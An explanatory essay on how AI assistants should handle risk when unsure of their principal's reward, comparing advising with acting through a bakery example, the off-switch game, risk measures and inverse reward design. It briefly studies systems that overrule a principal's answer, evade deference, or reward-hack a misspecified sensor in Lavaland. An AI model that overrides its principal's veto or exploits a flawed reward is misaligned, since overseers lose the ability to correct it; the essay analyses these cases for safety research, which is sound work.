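# Advising or acting: how AI systems should take risks when they do not know what their principal wants

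## What is the difference between advising and acting when the reward is unknown?

An AI system can help a person make decisions by recommending actions, which the person takes or refuses, or by taking the actions itself. In either role, the system seldom fully knows what the person wants, because people find it hard to spell out their goals. A badly stated goal can lead a competent system to bad results. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In much research on assistance, the designer therefore gives the system a range of goals the person might have, with a probability for each, and the system has to help before anyone has settled which goal is the true one.

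The *principal* is the person whose goals count and whom the system is meant to help.

### A bakery and its flour

Suppose the principal owns a bakery, and her assistant could switch her flour supplier to one of two mills. The cheap mill would save her a lot of money, but its flour varies from sack to sack, so on some mornings the bread would come out flat. The steady mill is slightly cheaper than her current supplier, and its flour is slightly more consistent. Only the owner knows how she weighs price against consistency.

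A *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the principal. She puts weight *w* on price and 1 − *w* on consistency, and we score each mill against her present one. The cheap mill gets +10 for price and −10 for consistency, so its reward is 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*). The steady mill gets +1 for each, so its reward is 1 whatever *w* is.

*Reward uncertainty* means that the assistant has a probability distribution over possible values of *w* rather than the true value. Suppose *w* is equally likely to be 0.8, for an owner who cares mostly about price, or 0.3, for one who cares mostly about consistency.

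| Choice | Reward if *w* = 0.8 | Reward if *w* = 0.3 | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present mill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady mill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheap mill | 6 | −4 | 1 | 5 |

The expected value is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by probability. The standard deviation measures their spread, which is roughly how far the reward tends to be from that average. The two new mills have the same expected value but very different spreads. A *risk-neutral* system ranks options by expected value alone, so it has no reason to prefer either mill. A *risk-averse* system also counts spread against an option, so it picks the steady mill.

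Choosing a mill is one decision in a long series, and the usual mathematical model of such a series is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (how much flour is in the store, which contract is running), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

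De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, assume that the assistant has all of this except the reward function, for which it has only a family of candidates. That family may not include the true reward function. For example, if the owner stays with her present mill because the miller is her brother, no value of *w* describes her preferences. This is one form of *misspecification*. Another is a wrong model of how the principal behaves.

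Watching the owner can change the probabilities. Suppose she throws out a batch of uneven loaves that she could have sold. If a consistency-minded owner would do this four times in five, and a price-minded owner once in five, Bayes' rule moves the probability that she is consistency-minded from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected value of the cheap mill then falls from +1 to −2. The size of the change in probability depends on those two frequencies, which come from a model of the owner and not from seeing the discarded loaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what a robot can infer from a person's action depends on that person's whole policy.

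### Whether the principal decides before the effect

When a system advises rather than acts, the principal decides whether its choice takes effect. An *advisory system* tells the owner about the cheap mill, and her flour stays the same unless she signs the contract. An *automating system* signs the contract itself, and the next delivery comes from the new mill. A *hybrid system* chooses whether to advise or act on each decision. It might reorder salt on its own but bring the flour contract to her. A *veto* is her refusal of a proposal before it takes effect.

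The same distinction shows in the mathematics. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ when someone takes action a in state s. If an automating system chooses a′, the next state follows T(s′ | s, a′). If an adviser recommends a′, the principal may still do something else, so in De Peuter and Kaski's formulation the probability of s′ becomes

Σₐ π(a | s, a′) · T(s′ | s, a),

where π(a | s, a′) is the probability that she takes action a after hearing the recommendation a′. If she refuses every bad proposal, π gives those proposals no weight. If she signs every paper that reaches her desk, π puts all its weight on a′ and the two formulas give the same result. An adviser whose advice the principal always follows has the effects of a system that acts.

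Whether a system is advising or automating depends partly on when the owner can refuse. A system that switches mills and lets the owner cancel after a month is automating, even if cancelling is easy, because a month's flour has already gone into the bread.

Shared control is harder to classify, since the person never lets go of the controls. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), a user steers a robot, and the software estimates from the steering which goal the user probably has. It then picks the movement with the lowest expected cost over the possible goals. De Peuter and Kaski count this as automation, which seems right, because the system chooses after the user's command and the robot moves without the user reviewing that choice. Similarly, the owner might type "find us cheaper flour", and the system might treat her words as evidence about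 *w* and sign with the steady mill without giving her a say on that contract. In their user study, Javdani and colleagues found that people finished tasks faster and with less input than under a more conventional method of blending control. But users gave mixed ratings and described a trade-off between speed and keeping control.

### From hidden goals to a game with two players

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) was one of the first general formulations of the problem. A person picks a goal from a finite list. The assistant can observe the world and the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns until one of them reaches the goal, and the assistant may choose to do nothing on its turn. This is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which means that part of the state, in this case the goal, is hidden.

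Fern and colleagues tested the model on twelve computer science graduate students in two small games. In one, the player crossed a grid of cells separated by doors, and the assistant opened a door ahead of each step. Two versions of the assistant cut the player's actions by 55% and 51% on average, while opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%. In the other game, the assistant fetched, mixed and heated ingredients for a dish it had to guess, and the reductions were 64% and 54%. Players could not ignore the assistant's help in this game, although they could ignore an open door in the first. The researchers also barred the assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl, because nobody can undo pouring.

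The kitchen assistant automates, while the door-opener is a borderline case. It opens a door without anyone's permission, but a wrong door leaves the player no worse off than no help would, since she can open another. In terms of risk, it is therefore much like a recommendation.

Fern and colleagues proved that a simple rule works well when the person can ignore the help. The assistant makes the offer that would be acceptable under the largest share, by prior probability, of the goals still possible. Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability. With 64 equally likely goals, the person refuses at most six times before only her true goal is left. The proof assumes that she takes every offer that serves her goal and loses nothing from offers that do not.

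Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, with habits that the assistant learns to predict, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated her as a second player. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. Both know the prior distribution over θ. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules specify neither aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies needs no information about the past beyond the current state and the robot's current probabilities over θ, so the two-player game reduces to a partially observable process with a single decision-maker.

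The robot in this game takes its own actions, so it automates. It has no aims apart from the human's. In economics, where the word "principal" comes from, an employee brings his own desires to the job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave out that problem, so their robot lacks only information. Such models are now called *assistance games*. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell included among them the off-switch game, which models when a robot would let a person turn it off.

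### Learning first, or learning while helping

One way to deal with an unknown reward is to learn it before acting. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program watches a person act and infers the reward that would explain the behaviour. In preference learning, the program asks the person which of two options is better, over many pairs. The system starts acting once it has an estimate of the reward.

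Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this two-phase arrangement as a special case of their game. They proved that because the robot acts alone in the second phase and gets no further evidence, its best policy then is to maximise the *mean* reward, which is the reward at the average value of θ. In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items as a demonstration, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If she makes two staples and the robot infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with all values equally likely, it should act as though θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples.

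The example also shows why a demonstrator should not simply do what is best for her at that moment. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a mixed pair would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making the mixed pair, she loses 0.02 during the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterward. A robot programmed to read every demonstration as an attempt to maximize immediate reward will misinterpret a principal who is trying to teach it.

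Learning first also has a practical weakness, because the learning phase ignores which decisions are coming. The bakery's assistant could spend a week asking the owner about rye flour when no rye contract is up for renewal. An assistant that learns while it helps can ask her about the supplier when the offer arrives, and reorder the salt in the meantime. De Peuter and Kaski credit this argument to Shah and colleagues, who compared assistance with reward learning in 2020 and argued that a system that learns while helping reduces the uncertainty that affects its own decisions. Shah and colleagues also showed that, once the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant again means solving one partially observable decision process.

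An assistant that waits until it is certain of the user's goal can end up hardly helping at all. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, observe that a robot may be unable to predict the goal with confidence until the user has almost reached it. Moving the arm nearer to several likely goals is useful long before that. Their method reached goals faster than predicting first and then acting, with less user input and fewer collisions between user and robot. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) introduces *delayed specification*, in which the assistant has to act now and receives the true reward function later. The assistant does best by balancing expected reward against keeping the ability to serve whichever reward turns out to be the true one. For the bakery, this would favour a short contract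 over a long one.

Until recently, researchers had developed these ideas mainly in very small environments. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's block placements and removals from about 200 to 158 and placed about a quarter of the finished structure. With real players, it also reduced the number of actions significantly. In one episode, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the human player broke a block, it removed the rest of the surplus. The assistant was learning while it helped, but it was also automating the work, so the correction came after the walls were built.

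So whether a system acts or only advises does not determine when it learns what its principal wants. An adviser could also finish a long questionnaire first and then only make recommendations.

### Advice as the main role

De Peuter and Kaski studied the same setting but gave the assistant a different job. It mainly makes suggestions, such as "have you considered doing this?", and the person is still the one who acts. Each response is evidence about both her reward and the biases that might lead her to reject good advice. The researchers also built a hybrid assistant that can make some changes directly.

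The word "agent" can mislead because these papers use it differently. De Peuter and Kaski, like Fern and colleagues, call the person "the agent" and the machine "the assistant", while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the robot the "agent" and the human the "principal". When De Peuter and Kaski write that an automating policy "cannot rely on the agent to prevent it from making bad decisions", the agent is the bakery owner.

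They use that phrase to justify a stronger claim: when the reward is uncertain, a system that automates "must necessarily be more risk-averse" than one that only advises. They make this claim in passing while reviewing earlier work and do not derive it there. For the bakery, it would mean that an adviser may reasonably suggest the cheap mill to the owner, while a system that signs contracts by itself should choose the steady one.

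## Why can an adviser propose riskier options than an automating system should take?

An assistant that signs contracts itself and ranks the two mills by expected value has no reason to prefer the steady one, since both are worth +1 on average. If it only recommends, it has a good reason to prefer the cheap one, because the owner can refuse. Suppose she judges the offer correctly. If she cares mostly about price, she signs and gains 6. If she cares mostly about consistency, she refuses, keeps her present mill and gets 0 instead of −4. The two cases are equally likely, so recommending the cheap mill is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 on average. Recommending the steady mill is worth only 1, because she would sign either way.

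So the two roles do call for different choices, as De Peuter and Kaski claim. The owner's veto removes only the bad half of the cheap mill's outcomes, so a wide spread is an advantage for the adviser. That advantage accounts for the whole difference, because the automating assistant in this example is indifferent to risk rather than averse to it. This already makes "must necessarily be more risk-averse" an odd description of an automating system.

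### Acting, proposing or stopping

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the comparison exact with a small model of a robot that has an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the model fits any system that can hand a decision to a person.

The game has one possible action, which gives the principal a reward of U. Leaving things as they are gives her 0. She knows U, but the system has only a probability distribution over it. The system moves first and can act at once, propose the action and wait for her answer, or stop. She decides only if the system proposes the action.

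| The system | She refuses | She allows |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | U | U |
| Proposes and waits | 0 | U |
| Stops | 0 | 0 |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the person's decision as a choice between a status quo and something new. In its example, the status quo is the best risotto recipe the person knows, and the robot suggests another. If she refuses the suggestion, she can still use her own recipe.

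Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the system's distribution, and stopping is worth 0. A principal who judges correctly allows the action when U is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise, so proposing is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of the larger of U and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0, proposing is worth at least as much on average as acting or stopping.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as their Theorem 1, which has two parts. If the principal judges correctly, proposing is never worse than the best the system could do alone. If the system gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, proposing is strictly better. The *value of the veto* is the size of the advantage:

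Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The value of the veto also equals the smaller of the average gain from the good cases, G = E[max(U, 0)], and the average loss from the bad cases, L = E[max(−U, 0)]. If the system would otherwise have acted, the veto is worth L, because the principal prevents those losses. If the system would otherwise have stopped, the veto is worth G, because she lets through good actions that it would have dropped. For the cheap mill, G is 3 and L is 2, so the veto is worth 2, which matches the difference between recommending the mill, worth 3, and signing for it, worth 1.

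The advantage of asking first shrinks as the system becomes surer of what its user wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel for its user. If the reward is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is already 90% sure that the user wants the hotel, and booking is worth 40 while asking is worth 40.5.

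Proposing has this advantage only if the bakery owner's refusals depend on U. Suppose she decided on the cheap mill by tossing a coin. The recommendation would then be worth half of +1, which is less than signing outright. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that if the person allows the action with a fixed probability, proposing it can never beat the better of acting and stopping. A refusal has value because it is more likely when the action is bad, unlike a power cut at the moment of signing.

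Theorem 1 also rests on assumptions about what the two parties know. In the original game the system has no relevant information that the principal lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and found cases where an assistant should sometimes act without asking even though the person is perfectly rational. In one of them, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one, and she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, with these rewards for running the code:

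| Her computer | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on the old version and allow on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs the old code and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. She had been vetoing good code on the old version because she could not tell it from the code that crashes her computer.

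Garber and colleagues also proved that the assistant can always defer to the owner without loss if it knows nothing relevant that she does not, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. The second condition matters especially for advice, because the owner's veto is more useful when the adviser gives her the mill's test results along with the contract.

### How spread turns into value

With a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, there is a formula for the value of a proposal. Let μ be the mean of U and σ its standard deviation. Then

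E[max(U, 0)] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of its area to the left of that point.

If an action has mean value −1 and standard deviation 2, a system that acts on it loses 1 on average, so an automating system should leave it alone. For a proposal, μ/σ is −0.5, Φ is about 0.309 and φ is about 0.352, so proposing it is worth −0.309 + 0.704, or about 0.40. An adviser should therefore propose the action even though it expects the action to be bad, because there is a 31% chance that the principal wants it, and she loses nothing by hearing about it if she does not.

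Now suppose the system can choose between option A, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and option B, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4.

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Value of acting | Value of proposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | about 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 | about 1.60 |

The automating system takes A. The adviser proposes B, which the principal can veto and which on average brings her 60% more than A does. A veto adds almost nothing to the value of A, because A is bad for her only about one time in 44, and then only slightly. She refuses B half the time, but gains a lot when she accepts it.

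If she refuses B and there is time for a second proposal, the adviser can propose A. If the two rewards are independent, proposing B first and then A is worth about 2.10. Showing her both at once and letting her pick the better one is worth about 2.16.

The value of a proposal always rises with σ when the mean stays the same. For a normal distribution, the rate of increase is φ(μ/σ), which is positive everywhere. Here is what happens to an option whose mean stays at −1:

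| Standard deviation | Value of acting | Value of proposing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.15 |
| 8 | −1 | 2.72 |

At a standard deviation of 4, an option that loses 1 on average is a better proposal than A, which gains 1 on average. For any distribution, not just a bell curve, moving probability outward from the middle while keeping the mean fixed adds equally to the gains and the losses. The principal collects the gains and refuses the losses, so the proposal's value cannot fall.

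The system should be only as uncertain as its evidence warrants, even though more uncertainty would strengthen its reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a noisy signal of a person's preferences. Its average reward was highest when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule gives for that signal. More uncertainty than that made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The same would be true of an adviser comparing thirty mills, because if it treats all thirty as equally uncertain, it cannot pick out the one that deserves the owner's time.

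### Does automation have to be risk-averse?

A system that maximises expected reward and can learn nothing more about what the principal wants does best by acting on the average reward, as the robot in the paperclip game did once its learning phase was over. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for any Markov decision process with a finite number of states. Such a system has no reason to mark options down for the spread of their possible rewards, so De Peuter and Kaski's "necessarily" is too strong.

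A policy and its environment together determine how often the system can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all states, of these expected visits multiplied by the state's reward. If the rewards are uncertain, the average total is the same sum, with each state's average reward in place of its reward. Two reward distributions with the same averages therefore give every policy the same score, however different their spreads. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this result to continuous sets of states and actions, provided that total rewards are bounded.

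In the bakery example, the owner's weight on price, *w*, has a mean of 0.55. At that weight, the cheap mill is worth 5.5 − 4.5 = 1, which is also its expected value under the full distribution. An automating assistant would therefore make the same choices if it ignored the spread of *w* and assumed it was exactly 0.55.

In De Peuter and Kaski's experiments, the automating system that watches a person and then takes over is risk-neutral, because it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Designers can add risk-aversion if they want it. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that methods for inferring a distribution over rewards often plan with the average or the single most probable one, and says people want robustness to reward uncertainty in fields such as healthcare and finance. People's desire for caution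 is a reason to build a cautious system, but the lack of a veto does not imply that the system should be cautious.

The argument about averages fails for an adviser because it assumes that how often each state is visited does not depend on the true reward. When a system advises, the next state depends on what the principal does, and what she does depends on her reward. The contract with the cheap mill exists only if it is worth 6 to her. An adviser that replaced her with the average owner would value its recommendation at 1 instead of 3 and would miss the reason for making it. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the argument also fails for any system that can still learn about the reward, so even a risk-neutral automating system may have reason to keep its options open, as under delayed specification.

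The claim is correct as a comparison between the two roles. Suppose options are considered one at a time, and the principal judges correctly and loses nothing by listening. The automating system should act only if the mean of U is above zero, while the adviser can gain from a proposal whenever there is any chance that U is above zero. An option with a positive mean must have some chance of a positive reward, so the adviser will propose everything the automating system would do, plus options with a poor average but some chance of being good. If the adviser can make only one proposal, it may propose the riskier option B instead of A.

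Both systems are risk-neutral, since each maximises the principal's expected reward from the final outcome. They rank the options differently because the same option leads to different outcomes in the two roles. If the system acts on B, the outcome has a standard deviation of 4 and an even chance of being a loss, but if it proposes B to a careful principal, the worst outcome is 0.

Making a system risk-averse can also discourage it from asking before it acts. Neth argues that some risk-averse decision rules lead a system to turn down free information, because they give extra weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead it. This cannot happen in the off-switch game if the principal never errs and her answer settles the matter, since proposing is then at least as good as acting for every value of U. But if her answers can be wrong, a system designed to give extra weight to the worst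 case may treat asking as a risk.

### When the principal makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. To cover such cases they replaced the perfect principal with a noisy one. Write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action with reward U. In their version,

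π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how noisy her decisions are. When β is near 0, she almost always allows good actions and refuses bad ones, and as β grows, her answers approach coin tosses. For any given β, she errs most often when U is close to zero, where an error makes little difference. Benavoli and colleagues derive a very similar curve by assuming that people have trouble telling apart two nearly equal options, such as two risottos that differ by a little butter.

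Theorem 2 gives the value of the veto for a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

The variance σ² measures how much the system does not know. The slope π′(U) is the rate at which the principal becomes more likely to allow an action as its reward increases, and E[π′(U)] is the average of that slope over the system's beliefs. This average roughly measures how well her answers follow her interests. The system's gain from her knowledge is the product σ²E[π′(U)].

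The second term is the average loss that her overrulings would cause if they came at random. C is the event that she overrules what the system would have done alone. If μ is positive, the system would have acted, and C means that she refuses. If μ is negative, it would have stopped, and C means that she allows the action. The factor |μ| is the distance of the system's average estimate from zero. The system should propose when the first term is larger than the second. When the first term is smaller, the system should act if μ is positive and stop if μ is negative. If her answers go against her interests on average, so that E[π′(U)] is negative, proposing is always the wrong choice.

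We can check this on the earlier example, with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. A perfect principal switches from refusing to allowing exactly at U = 0, so the average slope equals the height of the system's bell curve there, about 0.176. Multiplying by the variance of 4 gives 0.704. She overrules the system when U is positive, which has probability 0.309, and |μ| is 1, so we subtract 0.309 × 1. The result is 0.40, as before.

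In the toddler's case, σ² is small because the car has little uncertainty about what to do, and the child's answers hardly depend on the quality of the driving. The first term is therefore almost zero, but the second is not, because |μ| is large and a toddler may well press the button.

A cruder model of error makes A and B easier to compare. Suppose the principal gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the proposal is good or bad and however much is at stake. She then gets a share 1 − *e* of the gains G and a share *e* of the losses L, so a proposal is worth (1 − *e*)G − *e*L. For B, G and L are both about 1.60, so proposing it is worth about 1.60 × (1 − 2*e*). Acting on A is worth 1, so proposing B is better only if *e* is below about 0.19.

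| Error rate *e* | Propose B | Propose A | Act on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

A system that may only advise should compare the two middle columns. It should propose B until the principal's error rate, *e*, reaches about 0.27, and A beyond that. So how much risk an adviser should take depends on the principal's judgement as much as on the adviser's role, and if the principal is careless enough, the adviser should favour the safe option too. A hybrid system, which proposes B and carries out A whenever the principal refuses, can tolerate a higher error rate. It does better than carrying out A at once until *e* reaches about 0.34, again assuming that the two rewards are independent.

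The kind of error matters as well as its frequency. Proposing B beats acting on A until β is about 3, under the curve that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. A principal with that β gives the wrong answer to about 28% of proposals like B, well above the 19% limit for the crude kind of error. The limit is higher here because she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake.

Wängberg and colleagues dropped the assumption of a bell curve and let the two kinds of error differ. In the form their proof derives, the value of proposing is the gains, G, times the probability that she allows a good action, minus the losses, L, times the probability that she allows a bad one. For the option with mean −1 and standard deviation 2, G is about 0.40 and L about 1.40, so wrongly allowing the action does three and a half times as much damage, per percentage point of error, as wrongly refusing it. Even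 if she never refuses a good proposal, the adviser should not propose such an action if she allows more than 28% of the bad ones. The long shots that only an adviser would consider therefore depend most on her ability to refuse bad proposals. Experiments would have to measure how often real people manage to do that.

At the other extreme, when the system is already nearly sure that an option is good, a veto adds little, and a very small error rate can cancel that gain. In the table, proposing A becomes worse than acting on it once *e* passes about 0.4%. Neth finds the same in the hotel example. When the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants the room, asking is worth 0.5 more than booking, and a 1.2% chance of a misleading answer is enough to remove that gain.

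Neth points out that in the off-switch game, the principal's answer binds the system, so asking gives it information but also takes a choice away from it. If the assistant could instead weigh her answer and decide for itself, asking would never lower its expected reward. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Such a system consults its principal without giving her a veto, so it is still automating. Its decision to overrule her is also only as good as its initial probabilities, and Neth objects that these may be as hard to specify correctly as the reward itself.

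De Peuter and Kaski accept that the safety of advice depends on the principal being likely to reject bad suggestions. Their simulated people usually rejected them. They add that some biases could lead a person to follow bad advice, but that an assistant can allow for these biases if its model of the person includes them.

### The cost of bad proposals

The calculations so far ignore the time and attention the principal spends reading proposals. The adviser that does best in them makes many proposals she should refuse, including half of those like B and about seven in ten of those with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. Proposals of the second kind are worth 0.40 each on average, so the adviser should not make them if reading one takes time and attention worth more than that to her. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human oversight as a limited capacity to be used where it does the most good,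 and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns separate penalties to asking the person and to her oversight.

Bad proposals can also change how the principal treats later ones. De Peuter and Kaski assume that she responds to advice according to a fixed policy, so in their model a run of poor suggestions does not make her less willing to listen. But a bakery owner who has read about seven unsuitable mills may well throw away the eighth letter unopened. If she starts refusing more than about 37% of good proposals this way, proposing B is worth less than acting on A, even if she never accepts a bad proposal. Or she may get tired of reading and sign whatever arrives. Then proposing B is worth 0 to her, and she loses 1 on average from each proposal with a mean of −1, just as she would if the assistant had signed.

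## How should a system that acts alone treat a reward it does not know?

If the bakery's assistant signs contracts itself and maximises average reward, it will accept a small chance of a very bad contract for a slightly better average. Its designers may want it to be more cautious, and there are several rules they could give it.

### Four rules and three dairies

Suppose the assistant has to buy butter. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner cares mostly about price, a 30% chance that it's flavour and a 10% chance that it's regular deliveries. The rewards below are relative to her current dairy, which scores 0.

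| Dairy | Price (60%) | Flavour (30%) | Regular deliveries (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 10 | 4 | −12 |
| Farm | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Regional | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The simplest rule is to choose the dairy with the highest average reward. The *worst-case* rule is to choose the dairy whose lowest possible reward is highest. A *spread penalty* subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation from the average. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average reward over the worst cases that make up a chosen share of all cases. At a share of 20%, the discount dairy's worst cases are the 10% in which it is worth −12 and another 10% in which it is worth 4, so its score is −4.

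| Rule | Discount | Farm | Regional | Contract signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 5.5 | 2 | Discount |
| Worst case | −12 | 1 | 2 | Regional |
| Average minus one standard deviation | −0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | Farm |
| Average over the worst 20% | −4 | 2.5 | 2 | Farm |

The last two rules agree at these settings but may not at others. If the assistant subtracts less than about 0.14 standard deviations, it signs with the discount dairy, and if it subtracts more than about 1.14, it signs with the regional one. Under CVaR, it chooses the regional dairy when the share is below 15% and the discount dairy when the share is above about 62%. The table doesn't show which setting is right. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the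 road as a hazard, but an unfamiliar pattern on the floor poses less risk to a robot vacuum cleaner.

The spread penalty wrongly counts good surprises against an option. If the assistant subtracts 1.5 standard deviations, the farm dairy scores 0.9 and loses to the regional one. Now suppose the farm's butter loses its special flavour, so that the 10 in the table becomes a 4. The farm dairy is now worse for one possible owner and better for none, but its score rises to about 2.3 and the assistant signs with it. CVaR avoids this, because at a share of 20% the farm dairy scores 2.5 either way.

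Brown and colleagues built a method around CVaR. It maximises

λ · (average reward) + (1 − λ) · CVaR,

where λ = 1 gives a risk-neutral system and λ = 0 one that looks only at the worst cases. They tried it on a factory whose machines need expensive parts. Leaving a machine alone is cheap on average, but there is a small chance that it is very costly, and that chance grows as the machine ages. The risk-neutral policy never replaced a part. With λ = 0 and a share of 1%, the policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in the middle-aged ones. Settings in between gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

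Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the other three rules through a single formula. It scores an option with uncertain reward r at

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)].

This is the score the option would get if an opponent could move probability towards the low rewards but faced a penalty, scaled by β, for doing so. The score is the average when β is very large, because the penalty keeps the opponent from moving any probability, and the worst case when β is close to 0. For the butter contract, this score selects the discount dairy at β = 100, the farm at β = 10 and the regional dairy at β = 0.1.

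If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions, this is only an approximation, and Hahami and colleagues point out that it can fall below every reward the system considers possible. For the discount dairy at β = 1, the approximation gives −15.6, although no possible owner would value it below −12.

### The written reward as evidence

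These rules all need a probability distribution over rewards, but designers usually write down one reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how to get a distribution from that function. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the setting she had in mind when she wrote it.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought about. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive straight into it.

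The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training setting. Let w\* be the true reward's weights on features such as grass and lava, and let w̃ be the weights she wrote. Then

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the true value, under w\*, of what the robot does in training when it follows w̃. Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible w\*, given the w̃ she wrote.

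The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava does not affect what the robot does there. A reward that punishes lava heavily explains what Alice wrote just as well as one that ignores lava. Reading her reward therefore narrows the robot's beliefs about grass, which she made a decision about, but leaves its beliefs about lava, which she never considered, as wide as before.

The exact calculation needs a lot of computing power, because it compares her reward with every other reward she could have written, and each comparison involves solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first compares her reward with a random sample of alternatives. The second computes how the robot would behave in training under her reward, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations.

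Being unsure about lava doesn't make a robot cautious if it maximises average reward. If it thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, the average weight it gives lava is zero, so it takes the short route through. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample reward functions from its beliefs and plan for the worst of them.

They tested this in *Lavaland*, a grid of cells where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered a lava cell, and compared their method with a robot that took the written reward literally. There were four conditions:

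- **Side effects.** The robot could recognise lava, but the designer had set its weight without ever seeing its effect.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one of them and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The written reward came from a regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
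- **Classifier features.** A program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the written reward applied to those labels.

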